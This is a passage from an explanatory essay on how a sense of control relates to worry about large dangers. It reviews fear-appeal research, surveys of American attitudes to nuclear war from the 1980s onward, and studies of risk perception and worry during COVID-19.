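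An experiment could do better by measuring bodily signs of fear, such as sweating, while varying what people hear. It would have to distinguish suppressed fear from indifference, and both from a third possibility, suggested by Fuld and Nevin's reasoning, that people see a danger clearly but don't dwell on it because they can't affect it. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| What the researchers do | Suppressed fear | Indifference | Worry seems pointless |
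|---|---|---|---|
| Show the danger and measure bodily signs of fear | Strong signs, little reported worry | Weak signs | Weak or moderate signs |
| Make the danger more frightening but offer no remedy | Reported risk falls | Reported risk rises if the message is convincing | Reported risk rises, worry hardly changes |
| Offer a remedy that people believe in | People admit more danger than before | Little change | Worry rises |

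The third row is the most useful because it would show whether giving people control makes them more willing to say they are worried. But researchers would also need to measure bodily fear to distinguish suppressed fear from a sense that worry is pointless. Brown's smokers fit the second row's prediction for suppressed fear, since distressing pictures lowered the risk they reported. Their bodily reactions would show whether they were frightened or just thought the pictures were exaggerated.

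### From health warnings to catastrophes

Most experiments on fear appeals concern dangers that one person can do a lot about. The table gives results for five topics in the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, with the range of values consistent with the data.

| Topic of the message | Samples | Average effect (d) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental hygiene | 14 | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.28 |
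| Driving safety | 27 | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.33 |
| Smoking | 40 | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.40 |
| Disease prevention | 51 | 0.40 | 0.19 to 0.61 |
| Environment and society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |

The intervals overlap, so the topics may not really differ. More important for catastrophes, only 13 samples concerned the environment or society. Participants were about 23 years old on average, and more than half of the samples consisted of university students.

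Brushing protects a person's teeth whatever the neighbors do, so a message about tooth decay can truthfully promise that the remedy works and that the reader can manage it. A message about an asteroid can't promise that anything the reader does would help, so it can raise efficacy only by describing what space agencies might do. Witte's model has no obvious place for this proxy control. A man who trusts NASA to deflect asteroids might rate an impact as terrible and his own ability to stop it as nil. Subtracting threat from efficacy, as Witte does, would give him a negative score and predict avoidance, even though he is calm because he thinks someone else is dealing with the problem.

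Collective action doesn't fit the model well either. Witte compares the model with Slovic's map of hazards and puts nuclear reactor accidents and fallout from nuclear weapons among the dangers that combine high threat with low efficacy. Witte counts denying the risk, ignoring the reactor and protesting angrily as ways that people who live beside a reactor might control their fear. But a protest may get the reactor closed. Joining with others is often the only way to control a danger that no individual can prevent, so it would be a mistake to record it as a defensive reaction.

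Other evidence in the same chapter suggests that people near reactors did want to know what could be done. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European governments reassured the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Forty percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and another 43 percent wanted information about preventing accidents and the effects of radioactivity.

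Researchers also have little room to vary how severe a catastrophe seems. Nearly all of Witte's students rated AIDS as extremely serious, and differences appeared only when they ranked it against drowning, burning to death and other ways to die. Ratings of human extinction would probably cluster at the top of the scale in the same way. In the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, messages that stressed how bad a danger was, without stressing how likely it was to affect the reader, changed attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behavior. An honest warning about an asteroid impact is almost bound to be of this kind, because the reader will probably never see one.

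Avoidance also does the individual less harm when the danger is beyond her control. A smoker who refuses to think about lung cancer keeps smoking and may die of it, whereas a person who refuses to think about asteroids loses nothing, since she could not have prevented an impact. For an uncontrollable danger, defensive avoidance may be the most comfortable response available, although Witte's model classes it as a failure to protect oneself. It becomes harmful only when many people avoid the subject and governments feel no pressure to act.

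Finally, most of the experiments used messages about a threat to the reader personally, whereas a catastrophe threatens everyone. One experiment in the collection, published by Powell in 1965, compared frightening messages about threats to the listener, his family and the nation, and found effects of −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively. Each version had only 24 to 28 participants, all men, so the exact figures mean little, but they raise the possibility that a threat to everyone affects people less than a threat to the people they love.

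## Nuclear war: a danger most people felt unable to prevent

In the early 1980s, most Americans expected to die if a nuclear war broke out, and few thought they could help to prevent one. Yet the typical person seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it, according to *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of American adults. This suggests that a lack of control is not enough to make people worry.

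### What the typical American believed

Susan Fiske, a social psychologist, looked at people's beliefs, feelings and actions about nuclear war separately because they did not match. On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in a Chicago survey put it at one in two. In a national Gallup poll, about half of Americans called a nuclear war in the next ten years very or fairly unlikely, and about a quarter called it fairly likely.

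These answers are more consistent than they seem. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-in-three lifetime chance is about 1 percent a year, or 10 percent over ten years, which a person could reasonably call unlikely.

Most people expected a nuclear war to cause total destruction. When interviewers asked them to describe one, they usually spoke in general terms and mentioned ruined buildings and barren land more than injured people. About 70 percent rated their own chances of survival as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s. In a 1954 survey, 68 percent thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, but by the early 1980s most people no longer believed this.

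Over thirty years, Americans lost much of their confidence that they could survive a war and that the military could protect them from one. Yet Fiske found that in other ways people's responses had hardly changed since 1945. This counts against the idea that losing control over a danger is enough to make people worry about it. The comparison is rough, though, because by the 1980s people also thought a war somewhat less likely than they had in 1954, which could have hidden an increase in worry.

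People reported fear, sadness or worry when an interviewer raised the subject, but otherwise rarely thought about it. About 77 percent supported a mutual freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone wrote to a politician, signed a petition, or joined or gave money to an antinuclear group. Fiske found no evidence that people expected such actions to have any effect. Similarly, in surveys that Bosch and Adams tabulated, 29 percent of 327 students in Finland and 33 percent of 57 at Wesleyan University in Connecticut thought they personally could do anything about nuclear war.

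People who worried little about nuclear war disagreed about whether it could be prevented. Fiske describes a preliminary survey in which Hamilton and colleagues sorted people by their outlook on the threat. Romanticists trusted human goodness to prevent a war and reported little worry. Altruistic fatalists thought a war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, so they tried to do good in the meantime, and they also reported little anxiety. Deterrentists, who relied on a strong arsenal to prevent war, worried somewhat, and disarmists worried most.

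### Activists and survivalists

Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw (1983) compared a sample of the Chicago public with two small groups who had acted on the threat of nuclear war. Antinuclear activists protested, wrote letters and gave money. Survivalists built shelters, stored food and planned how to evacuate their families. The study asked people how likely a war was, whether it could be prevented or survived, how much they worried about it and who was responsible for preventing it. It also measured how much control they felt over their own lives and over politics.

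The table combines their results with Fiske's description of the typical citizen. The results are taken from summaries by Fiske and in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986).

| | Typical citizen | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can citizens help to prevent a nuclear war? | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Can a person survive one? | Mostly no | No | Yes |
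| How likely is a war? | Fairly unlikely | More likely than other citizens think | Relatively likely |
| Reported worry | Seldom worried | More than other citizens | Not worried |
| Action | Almost none | Political | Preparing to survive |

Activists and survivalists both thought nuclear war relatively likely, and both believed they could do something about it, but only the activists worried. Activists believed that people acting together could prevent a war (collective efficacy), while survivalists believed that they could survive one through their own efforts (personal control). If a survey had asked only whether people could "do anything about nuclear war", members of both groups could have said yes, and their opposite levels of worry would have canceled out in the results. This may help explain why surveys with vaguely worded questions, such as the Canadian one about terrorism, find such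 weak links between control and worry.

The pattern would make sense if the two beliefs had opposite effects. People who expect to survive in a shelter have less to fear, while people who think citizens can stop a war have a reason to keep thinking about it. By Fiske's account, activists thought about it for several minutes a day. Typical citizens held neither belief, and their worry seems to have fallen between that of the other two groups.

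Tyler and McGraw's comparison cannot show that the beliefs caused the difference in worry, because people chose to become activists or survivalists. Someone who has spent his savings on a shelter has a motive to believe it will work, and someone who joins a peace group because she is already worried will meet people there who are sure that petitions matter. The groups also differed in other ways. Activists felt more control over their lives in general and had friends and relatives who approved of what they did, while survivalists felt little control over their lives and attributed the danger to historical forces. The evidence that activists worried more is also mixed, since they reported more worry than other people in only some of the studies Fiske reviewed.

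A smaller study shows how hard it was to find comparable groups. Darland (1985), in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*, surveyed 34 activists from groups in East Lansing, Michigan, and 59 other people. The activists were more concerned, thought a war more likely and more severe, and felt more political efficacy and more personal responsibility for the problem. But they also averaged nearly nine years older and had about two more years of education. Of the other 59 people, 39 came from a psychology class on social movements, and Darland had to move two respondents to the activist group because their answers showed how active they were. People who choose such a class are probably more interested in protest than most, which would make the real differences larger than the ones she found.

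Darland also drew on Alan Marsh's earlier finding that efficacy alone did not make people willing to protest. The most willing had high political efficacy and little trust in the authorities. People who felt effective but trusted the authorities saw no need to protest because they were content with how others were handling the problem. Proxy control can therefore make people feel no need to use the control they think they have.

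A dissertation, *The possibility of nuclear war*, found a similar pattern for distress. Among 116 adults surveyed, those who believed that citizens could reduce the chance of war, whether alone or together, tended to be more distressed about it, while those who trusted political leaders tended to be less distressed. Both beliefs imply that someone can control the danger, but they were linked to distress in opposite directions. The sample was better educated than the American public, and the correlations do not show whether the beliefs or the distress came first.

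### Messages meant to frighten or encourage

Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986) used protection motivation theory to predict who would intend to take antinuclear action. Fiske reports that the combination of thinking a war likely and thinking it severe predicted this intention well, as did feeling capable of political action and believing that such action works. These correspond to the theory's four main beliefs, so the theory seems to carry over from smoking and disease to a danger that no individual can prevent, provided the protective action is political. However, the theory predicted intentions here, and Americans were much readier to support a nuclear freeze than to act to bring one about.

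To test whether feeling effective makes people act, McClenney and Neiss (1989) ran an experiment comparing three kinds of message about nuclear arms control. One aimed to make people feel effective, another to frighten them, and the third only to inform them. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to take action than men who received either of the other messages, whereas women who received it were more likely to act. McClenney and Neiss attributed this to how men learn to respond to fear, which they called the "macho" response.

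The extended parallel process model would predict that reversal only if the men had felt less able to act than the women, which was not McClenney and Neiss's explanation. This single result, which went opposite ways for men and women, could also be due to chance and would need replication before campaigners relied on it. The clearer finding is that the encouraging message worked no worse than the frightening one among men but worse among women, so making people feel effective was not a reliable way to get everyone to act.

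The same researchers found that attitudes led to behavior through intentions, and that people who showed less denial were more likely to act. The dissertation version, also titled *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, adds that a sense of power over political events directly affected intentions. This part of the work relies on statistical modeling, so the data are consistent with efficacy leading to action but may also be consistent with other causal orders.

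### The Day After

On November 20, 1983, the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a television movie about a nuclear attack on the United States. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, puts the audience at about 100 million, while other researchers put it at more than 80 million. Three weeks earlier, the Sunday supplement *Parade* had already carried an article by the astronomer Carl Sagan on nuclear winter, the theory that a nuclear war would darken the skies and freeze crops around the world (Powell, 2023).

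The film focused on what a war would do to people and did not address whether political action could prevent one. It therefore resembled the messages in fear-appeal experiments that frighten people without offering a remedy, except that much of the country saw it at once. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, predicted that viewers would become less willing to try to stop nuclear war, because the film would frighten them without showing how to remove the threat.

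The film's clearest effect was on attention. In the studies Fiske reviewed, people said they thought more about nuclear war afterward and were far less likely to say they put it out of their minds. They became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Some worried more, especially the less educated. The added attention faded within several weeks. People who had not watched the film also thought more about nuclear war, so the cause was probably the publicity more than the film itself.

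Political views barely changed. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. They found no change in views on weapons or war, and no new antinuclear movement. Support for President Reagan rose unexpectedly, which they compared to a country rallying around its leader in a crisis. Frightened viewers may have turned to the person who could do something about the danger, but the surveys did not test this. A study of an earlier film about Hiroshima and Nagasaki also found greater anxiety but no change in policy views.

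Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy, but Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) later reported in *Fallout From The Day After* that this sense of efficacy fell. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterward. After the broadcast, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and were less keen to survive it. Their emotional reactions were also more passive.

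Yet Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents were also more likely to say they intended to take antinuclear action, especially if they had watched the film. Under protection motivation theory, a loss of efficacy alone would have made them less likely to. Perhaps the film made a war seem so much worse or more immediate that this outweighed the loss. The researchers had no comparison group that had escaped the publicity, so they could not separate the film's effects from those of the argument about it.

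People also rarely acted on their intentions. Fiske reports that the White House, Congress, the networks and the newspapers received no flood of mail or calls. People did call an antinuclear number shown on television and contact groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but mostly to ask for information.

Viewers may also have differed from nonviewers before they saw the film. McClenney and Neiss found that the film had no significant effect on their participants, but that those who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch it. Any study that finds future activists among the viewers may therefore have found people who already felt effective. The result also suggests, in line with Fuld and Nevin's argument, that people look for information about a danger when they think they can use it.

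### Numbness or ordinary inattention

Fiske compared the typical American to a friend who had cancer. The friend had about a one-in-three chance of dying of it and believed she could do nothing to change the odds. If anyone asked, she said she was afraid, but she seldom worried and went on with her normal life. Some people thought she was brave and others thought she was suppressing her fear, and psychologists disagreed about the public in much the same way.

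Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, thought that people lose feeling to protect themselves from a threat they cannot bear. He called this psychic numbing. In their article for the Bulletin, Sandman and Valenti used this idea to advise peace activists. Paul Slovic later used the same term for a different idea, people's insensitivity to large numbers of victims, which does not require fear.

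Polls showed that Americans knew the danger was serious, so Sandman and Valenti ruled out apathy. They also ruled out paralysis by terror, because adults who did nothing admitted to little fear. Partly for these reasons, they concluded that these adults were "actively working at not caring", and that the effort left them with little energy to act. They distinguished this from the partial numbing that lets people get through the day. Even Helen Caldicott, the pediatrician whose speeches about the effects of a nuclear bomb had recruited thousands of activists, said that most of the time she did not think about nuclear war.

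A person can know that a danger is serious and still not think about it much. Fiske pointed out that most people pay little attention to politics and do little about any political issue beyond voting, if they vote at all. In a second review, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, Fiske (1987) found people's inaction on nuclear war unsurprising because they responded similarly to other political issues. She also warned psychologists against assuming that everyone else shared their alarm. She argued that it is not irrational to stay calm and do nothing if citizens are right that they cannot affect the outcome, and that nobody really knows whether they can.

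The two explanations predict different responses when an event forces people to think about nuclear war. Numb people would try harder to avoid the subject, while inattentive people would think about it for a while, feel what they normally would about it, and then go back to other things. After the film *The Day After*, people mostly responded in the second way. The film left many people feeling passive and hopeless, as Lifton might have expected, but people thought more about nuclear war, said they put it out of mind less, and returned to normal within weeks.

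In the dissertation on distress, people who tried to cope with the nuclear threat by escape or avoidance were *more* distressed, contrary to the study's hypothesis. If avoidance numbed them, they should have reported less distress. More likely, distress makes people try to avoid the subject, and they don't fully succeed. People who distanced themselves from the threat did report less distress, but they may have been numb or may never have been very interested.

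Most measures of psychic numbing can mistake a lack of interest in politics for numbness. According to Kause and colleagues, one study asked whether people considered nuclear war a critical issue, tried to learn about it, discussed it, and blocked their feelings about it. A person who found politics boring would look numb on most of those questions. Clinical interviews have found deep fear in some people, but Fiske noted that these people were not typical of the population. She thought researchers needed to conduct in-depth interviews with a representative sample, which nobody had yet done.

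Sandman and Valenti advised against further frightening people who were already frightened. They reported that activists had begun to doubt Caldicott's style of speech when a listener interrupted one such speech to ask what the audience could do. They recommended anger, love, hope and action instead of fear. Anger directs attention to whoever is responsible, and love gives people someone to protect. Hope includes the belief that a solution exists (response efficacy) and that one's own contribution counts (self-efficacy). Action helps because people who have signed a petition, even out of politeness, become more willing to read about the issue to justify having signed.

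They also described a circle in which people who feel powerless to prevent a war try not to think about it, and people who do not want to think about it find it convenient to feel powerless. If so, low perceived control can be both a cause of avoiding the subject and an excuse for it. Surveys that find less worry among people who feel powerless therefore cannot show whether the powerlessness or the avoidance came first.

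The advice depends less on psychic numbing than it seems to. Fiske doubted that most people were numb, but she also recommended giving them actions that they could manage and that they believed would work. She disagreed with Sandman and Valenti about publicity. They thought horrifying films would make numb people number, although they admitted that studies of fear appeals mostly found that the scariest messages worked best. They replied that those studies dealt with people who were not already very afraid. Fiske wanted to keep nuclear war in the news because attention strengthens whatever people already feel, and most already favored a freeze. Evidence from *The Day After* supports her view that attention increases concern, but the increase was brief and led to little political action.

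The freeze movement may be the best evidence that hope moves people to act. An estimated three-quarters of a million people marched for disarmament in New York on June 12, 1982, perhaps a third of one percent of the American population by Darland's calculation. Sandman and Valenti thought the campaign attracted millions because it offered a believable remedy, and that many left by 1985 because they no longer believed in it. This is plausible, since the weapons were still there. But news coverage had also faded, and some people may have joined because the freeze was in the news and left when it no longer was.

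### Research and polls since the Cold War

Research on how people respond to nuclear weapons nearly stopped after the Cold War. Kause and colleagues found that most of the 256 articles they reviewed dated either from around the end of the Cold War or from 2020 onward. The older articles were mostly psychological and dealt with concern, anxiety and numbing. The newer ones come mainly from political science and often examine when people would approve of using nuclear weapons. Only nine articles studied activists, and 57 used representative samples of the general population. Zia Mian, one of the researchers, said in Princeton SPIA's *Renewed Interest in People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that they had found very few recent studies of risk perception, worry or activism.

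Researchers studying nuclear war have approached perceived control in several ways. Some used protection motivation theory to predict activism. Others used locus-of-control scales, which measure whether people think they themselves, powerful others or chance shape events, including nuclear policy. These scales suit this subject better than a general question about control because they distinguish personal control, proxy control and fatalism.

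A third form is part of a 1991 scale of nuclear anxiety, which treats "despair", meaning hopelessness and powerlessness about the future because of nuclear weapons, as one dimension of anxiety. Anyone who feels powerless therefore scores as more anxious, even if she rarely thinks about the subject. Another dimension, "urgency", includes wanting to eliminate the possibility of nuclear war at high cost. People who think action is worthwhile may score higher on it. A researcher could thus find that perceived control lowers nuclear anxiety or raises it, depending on the dimension she used, because the questions are partly about control.

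After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Riad, Drobov and colleagues surveyed university students in Czechia for *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* (2023). About 42 percent said they felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war, 45 percent thought the chance of one in their lifetimes was very high, and 67 percent thought that eliminating the possibility at any price should be everyone's highest priority. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, Riad explains that the team had to adapt questions from Cold War studies because newer ones hardly existed. Students with more general anxiety and depression had much more nuclear anxiety, so some may have been reporting how they felt about life as a whole.

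Polls show that Americans are again about as pessimistic about nuclear war as they were in the early 1980s. In a YouGov poll from November 2025, 46 percent thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and 37 percent thought it unlikely. In the Gallup poll from the early 1980s, between a quarter and a half thought a war likely within ten years. The questions differed, but neither poll suggests that most people thought the danger negligible. Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025) reports that 69 percent in the YouGov poll thought nuclear weapons made the world more dangerous.

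YouGov also found that about two-thirds of Americans were worried about personally experiencing a nuclear war. In February 2026, Issues & Insights (2026) reported that 62 percent were concerned about nuclear conflict involving the United States, Russia or China, but only 27 percent were very concerned. These figures do not contradict Fiske's finding that people seldom worry, because respondents were asked about the subject. In the 1980s, most people also said they were afraid when asked. To find out whether people worry more now than they did then, a pollster would have to ask how often nuclear war comes to mind.

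People want government action as much as they did during the freeze campaign. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports a YouGov poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 91 percent wanted the United States to negotiate a new agreement with Russia to keep or lower the limits on nuclear weapons. The Initiative campaigns against nuclear dangers and helped commission the poll, but in a Gallup survey reported by Semafor, eight in ten Americans similarly called preventing the spread of nuclear weapons a very important foreign policy goal. As in the 1980s, people can want their leaders to control the danger without thinking they can do anything about it themselves.

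Perceived risk has also changed during the war in Ukraine. In March 2022, 71 percent of Americans told AP-NORC (2026) pollsters that the war had made the use of nuclear weapons somewhere in the world more likely. By February 2026, 49 percent said so, and the share who thought it had become a lot more likely had fallen from 25 to 10 percent. Four years without a nuclear attack may have reassured people, or they may have grown used to the threats. Either could have happened without people feeling any more control over the war.

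Trust in the person who controls the weapons may matter more. AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026) reports that 92 percent of Democrats had little or no trust in the president to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, compared with 20 percent of Republicans. In the YouGov poll three months earlier, 57 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans thought a nuclear war likely. The partisan gap fits the dissertation's finding that people who trust their leaders are less distressed. It also fits the simpler explanation that people answer questions about war according to what they think of the president. In the early 1980s, with another Republican in the White House, Fiske found that beliefs about nuclear war differed surprisingly little by political ideology. If the gap reversed under a Democratic president, that would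 show it depends on who is in charge, but not whether people's fear of war had really changed.

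## Pandemics: a danger individuals can partly avoid

People can do little to protect themselves from a nuclear war, but in a pandemic they can lower their own chance of infection by wearing a mask or staying at home. But whether the pandemic stops depends on what everyone else does. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 2, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If people avoid each other enough to bring the average down to 0.9, one case leads on average to about a third of a case in the tenth round, and the outbreak dies out. Someone who stays at home protects themselves and anyone they might have infected, but hardly changes the average.

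People have personal control over their exposure to a pandemic, while preventing one takes collective action, which governments usually organize. Researchers have asked thousands of people about both kinds of control, and their answers can be used to test whether the two affect concern differently.

### Surveys before COVID-19

*Perceived threat, risk perception, and efficacy beliefs related to SARS* (de Zwart, Veldhuijzen and colleagues, 2009) reports a telephone survey from the fall of 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. Interviewers asked 3,436 people in five European countries, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong about SARS and eight other diseases. The survey measured the four main beliefs in protection motivation theory: severity, vulnerability, response efficacy and self-efficacy. All four concern people's own protection, not whether a country could stop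 an outbreak.

The same interviews covered bird flu. *Avian Influenza Risk Perception, Europe and Asia* (2007) combined seriousness and vulnerability into one score for perceived risk. It halved the seriousness rating (1 to 10), multiplied it by the vulnerability rating (1 to 5), and took the square root. Someone who rated the seriousness of bird flu 8 and their own vulnerability 2 therefore got the same score, 2.8, as someone who rated both 4.

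*Risk perceptions of COVID-19 around the world* (Dryhurst, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that perceived risk from bird flu was higher in Asia than in Europe, but not high in absolute terms. De Zwart's team speculated that living through SARS had convinced people that a new epidemic could be controlled. SARS may also have made such a disease easier to imagine, which would raise perceived risk. A comparison of regions can't separate the two effects.

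New diseases may also reverse the optimistic bias. *Monitoring of risk perceptions and correlates of precautionary behaviour*, which reports seven Dutch surveys about bird flu from 2006 and 2007, notes that people are more likely to think they are in greater danger than others of their age and sex when a risk is new and seems uncontrollable.

Bish and Michie (2010), in *Demographic and attitudinal determinants of protective behaviours during a pandemic*, reviewed 26 studies of what people did in outbreaks such as the 2009 swine flu. People took more precautions if they thought the disease was more dangerous or that the precautions worked. *Key factors for promoting protective behaviours in future pandemics* (2026), a summary of eleven reviews, likewise found that people who believed in protective measures and trusted the authorities were consistently more likely to follow the advice. These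 reviews explain behavior, though, and someone who washes her hands because she is sure it works may be more or less worried than someone who does not.

### Ten countries in the spring of 2020

Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, Dryhurst and colleagues surveyed 6,991 people in ten countries. They measured concern with a six-question index that combined worry and perceived risk, including how worried people were about the virus and how likely they thought they were to catch it. Average scores ranged from 4.78 to 5.45 out of 7, with the highest in Britain.

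The researchers measured personal efficacy by asking how much difference people thought their own actions made to limiting the spread of the virus, and collective efficacy by asking the same about the actions "your country is taking". The second question mixes collective efficacy with proxy control, since a country's actions include government orders as well as what citizens do together. Neither question measured whether people thought they could avoid catching the virus themselves.

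The table gives each belief's standardized coefficient as a predictor of perceived risk. The estimates control for the other belief, trust, values, experience with the virus, and demographic characteristics. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Country | Own actions make a difference | Country's actions make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.10* | −0.15* |
| Australia | 0.08 | −0.07 |
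| Germany | 0.16* | −0.04 |
| Italy | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Japan | −0.02 | −0.15* |
| Mexico | 0.07 | −0.20* |
| South Korea | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| Spain | 0.10* | −0.13* |
| Sweden | 0.24* | −0.08 |
| United Kingdom | 0.04 | −0.11* |
| United States | 0.12* | −0.20* |

People who thought their own actions mattered saw more risk, and people who thought their country's actions mattered saw less. Both results were significant in only two countries, Spain and the United States, but no significant result was in the opposite direction. The link between personal efficacy and perceived risk was strongest in Sweden, where the government relied on advice more than on lockdowns. Swedes may have felt that more depended on them, though with only ten countries this is a guess.

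Personal efficacy accounted for only 1.6 percent of the variation in perceived risk, and collective efficacy for 0.4 percent. People's views on whether government interferes too much in everyday life accounted for 4.8 percent, and those who objected to interference saw less risk.

Collective efficacy had the larger coefficient but accounted for less of the variation in perceived risk. Dryhurst and colleagues calculated each belief's share by multiplying its coefficient by its simple correlation with perceived risk. Their figures imply that this correlation was about 0.16 for personal efficacy but only about −0.03 for collective efficacy, so belief in the country's actions hardly predicted perceived risk on its own. Probably the same people tended to believe in both their own actions and their country's, and the two beliefs' opposite associations with perceived risk partly canceled out. A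 survey that asked only whether "we" can control the virus could easily have found no link with perceived risk.

Trust followed a similar pattern. People who trusted politicians to handle the pandemic saw slightly less risk (−0.06), while people who trusted scientists (0.08) or doctors and nurses (0.09) saw slightly more. Politicians were promising to manage the danger, while scientists and doctors were often warning about it.

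*Predicting and comparing COVID-19 risk perceptions across the Netherlands and Belgium* found the same pattern among 668 university students that spring. Students who felt more able to take the recommended precautions saw a greater threat, as did those with less faith in collective action or less trust in their government. In Britain, Dryhurst's team repeated its survey until January 2021. According to the publisher, Taylor & Francis, people's values and sense of personal efficacy continued to matter more for perceived risk than reported case numbers did.

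### Distress and useful worry

Chinese surveys from the same months seem to show a different pattern, in which people who thought COVID-19 less controllable felt worse. In *Analyzing Risk Communication, Trust, Risk Perception, Negative Emotions, and Behavioral Coping Strategies*, Gu, He and colleagues (2022) surveyed 735 people, most of them aged 18 to 24, online between April and July 2020. They asked how controllable people thought the pandemic was in five respects, including transmission, cure and prevention. Those who thought it less controllable reported more frequent worry, fear and anxiety (a coefficient of 0.31).

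Gu and colleagues called their controllability ratings "risk perception", so anyone who reads only their conclusion will learn that risk perception produces negative emotions, when they actually measured a lack of perceived control. They also didn't specify in their questions who would do the controlling. In China in 2020, most people would presumably have thought of the government and the medical system, so the result is consistent with the reassuring effect of collective efficacy in Dryhurst's data.

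The negative emotions correlated only weakly with precautions such as wearing masks (0.09) and more strongly with panic buying and hoarding (0.24). Worry that comes from feeling that nobody is in control may therefore be a poor guide to useful action.

In *Effects of risk exposure on emotional distress among Chinese adults*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a sense of control protects people exposed to COVID-19 from distress. They analyzed answers that 2,774 adults gave in the first ten days of February 2020, and scored distress from 4 to 20 by how often people felt panic, worry, anger and emptiness. People who had been infected or in close contact with a case scored about 3.2 points higher than people with no exposure. This difference was 0.18 points smaller for each additional point of perceived controllability, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a reduction of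 0.362 to an increase of 0.002. For people whose relatives had been exposed, the interval was wider and also included zero. Xiong and colleagues treat this as evidence that control protects people, but it is weak evidence at best.

Distress and worry can also affect the same person in different ways. Solymosi, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Functional and dysfunctional fear of COVID-19*, adapted a distinction from research on fear of crime. Functional worry leads people to take precautions that make them feel safer, without reducing their quality of life. Worry is dysfunctional when people say that the worry or the precautions have reduced their quality of life.

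A survey covered 1,100 people in ten British cities in May 2020 and 1,019 in June. In May, 64 percent had worried in the previous three weeks about catching COVID-19, 91 percent took precautions, and 81 percent said that their precautions made them feel at least moderately safer. The dysfunctionally worried had the most anxiety, anger and loneliness and were the least satisfied with their lives. The functionally worried did better on these measures than people who were not worried at all.

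Some of this result follows from the definitions. A group defined by a fall in quality of life is likely to be unhappy. Worry also counts as functional only if precautions make the person feel safer, so the classification can't test whether believing in precautions makes worry useful. The groups did not differ in how well they followed the lockdown rules, which is more informative because it suggests that dysfunctional worry made people unhappy without changing how careful they were.

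Worry did predict precautions in the United States. Layne, in *Dickinson Professor and Alumnae Examine What Drives COVID-19 Preventative Behaviors*, describes two surveys of 738 Americans, two weeks apart in April 2020. Worry predicted people's precautions better than their estimates of their chances of catching the disease or dying of it. Perhaps worry made less difference in Britain because lockdown rules left people fewer choices.

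### Which came first, control or calm?

These surveys cannot show whether feeling in control makes people calm or being calm makes them feel in control. Someone who is not anxious may conclude that an epidemic is manageable. In the small COVID-19 experiment described earlier, participants who came to see more risk then reported less control, which suggests that being calm does affect people's sense of control.

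Precautions make the relationship between control and worry harder to interpret. Dryhurst and colleagues point out that perceiving a risk can lead people to protect themselves, which can then make the risk seem smaller. Suppose a man starts out unworried and with no sense of control. He hears about deaths in his city, becomes worried, buys masks and begins to feel some control. After a month of wearing them, he feels well protected and worries less. If everyone reacted this way, a survey of people at the first and second stages would find that those who felt more control worried more, while a survey of people at the second and third stages would find that they worried less.

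Outside events can also change perceived control and worry at the same time. When a government brings an outbreak under control, people will rightly see it as more controllable and worry less, even if neither change causes the other. Following the same people over time does not solve this problem. Between Solymosi and colleagues' two surveys, for example, weekly deaths in Britain fell from 3,810 to 1,588 and the government relaxed the lockdown.

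A longer gap between measuring fear and measuring behaviour helps a little. *Managing Fear During Pandemics* (Mertens, Engelhard and Novacek, 2023) cites a study in which fear of COVID-19 at the start of the pandemic predicted who got vaccinated 14 months later. The vaccination can't have caused the earlier fear, but a lasting trait, such as being careful about one's health, could have caused both. To rule that out, researchers have to change what randomly chosen people believe.

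### The fatalism experiment

For *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues recruited 1,859 Americans and 1,751 Britons online between March 26 and 29, 2020, when Britain had just gone into lockdown and American states were introducing restrictions. They assigned participants at random to three groups. One group read that a person with the virus would infect two others on average, another read that the figure was five, and the third read nothing. The first two groups also saw a diagram of how the virus would spread. Both figures fell within the range of expert estimates at the time, one to six, so the researchers did not have to deceive anyone.

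Participants then estimated, from 0 to 100, how many people would catch the virus from one contagious person. They also rated how likely they were to wash their hands frequently, work from home and avoid meeting people at high risk, over the next week and in two months if the outbreak was still going on.

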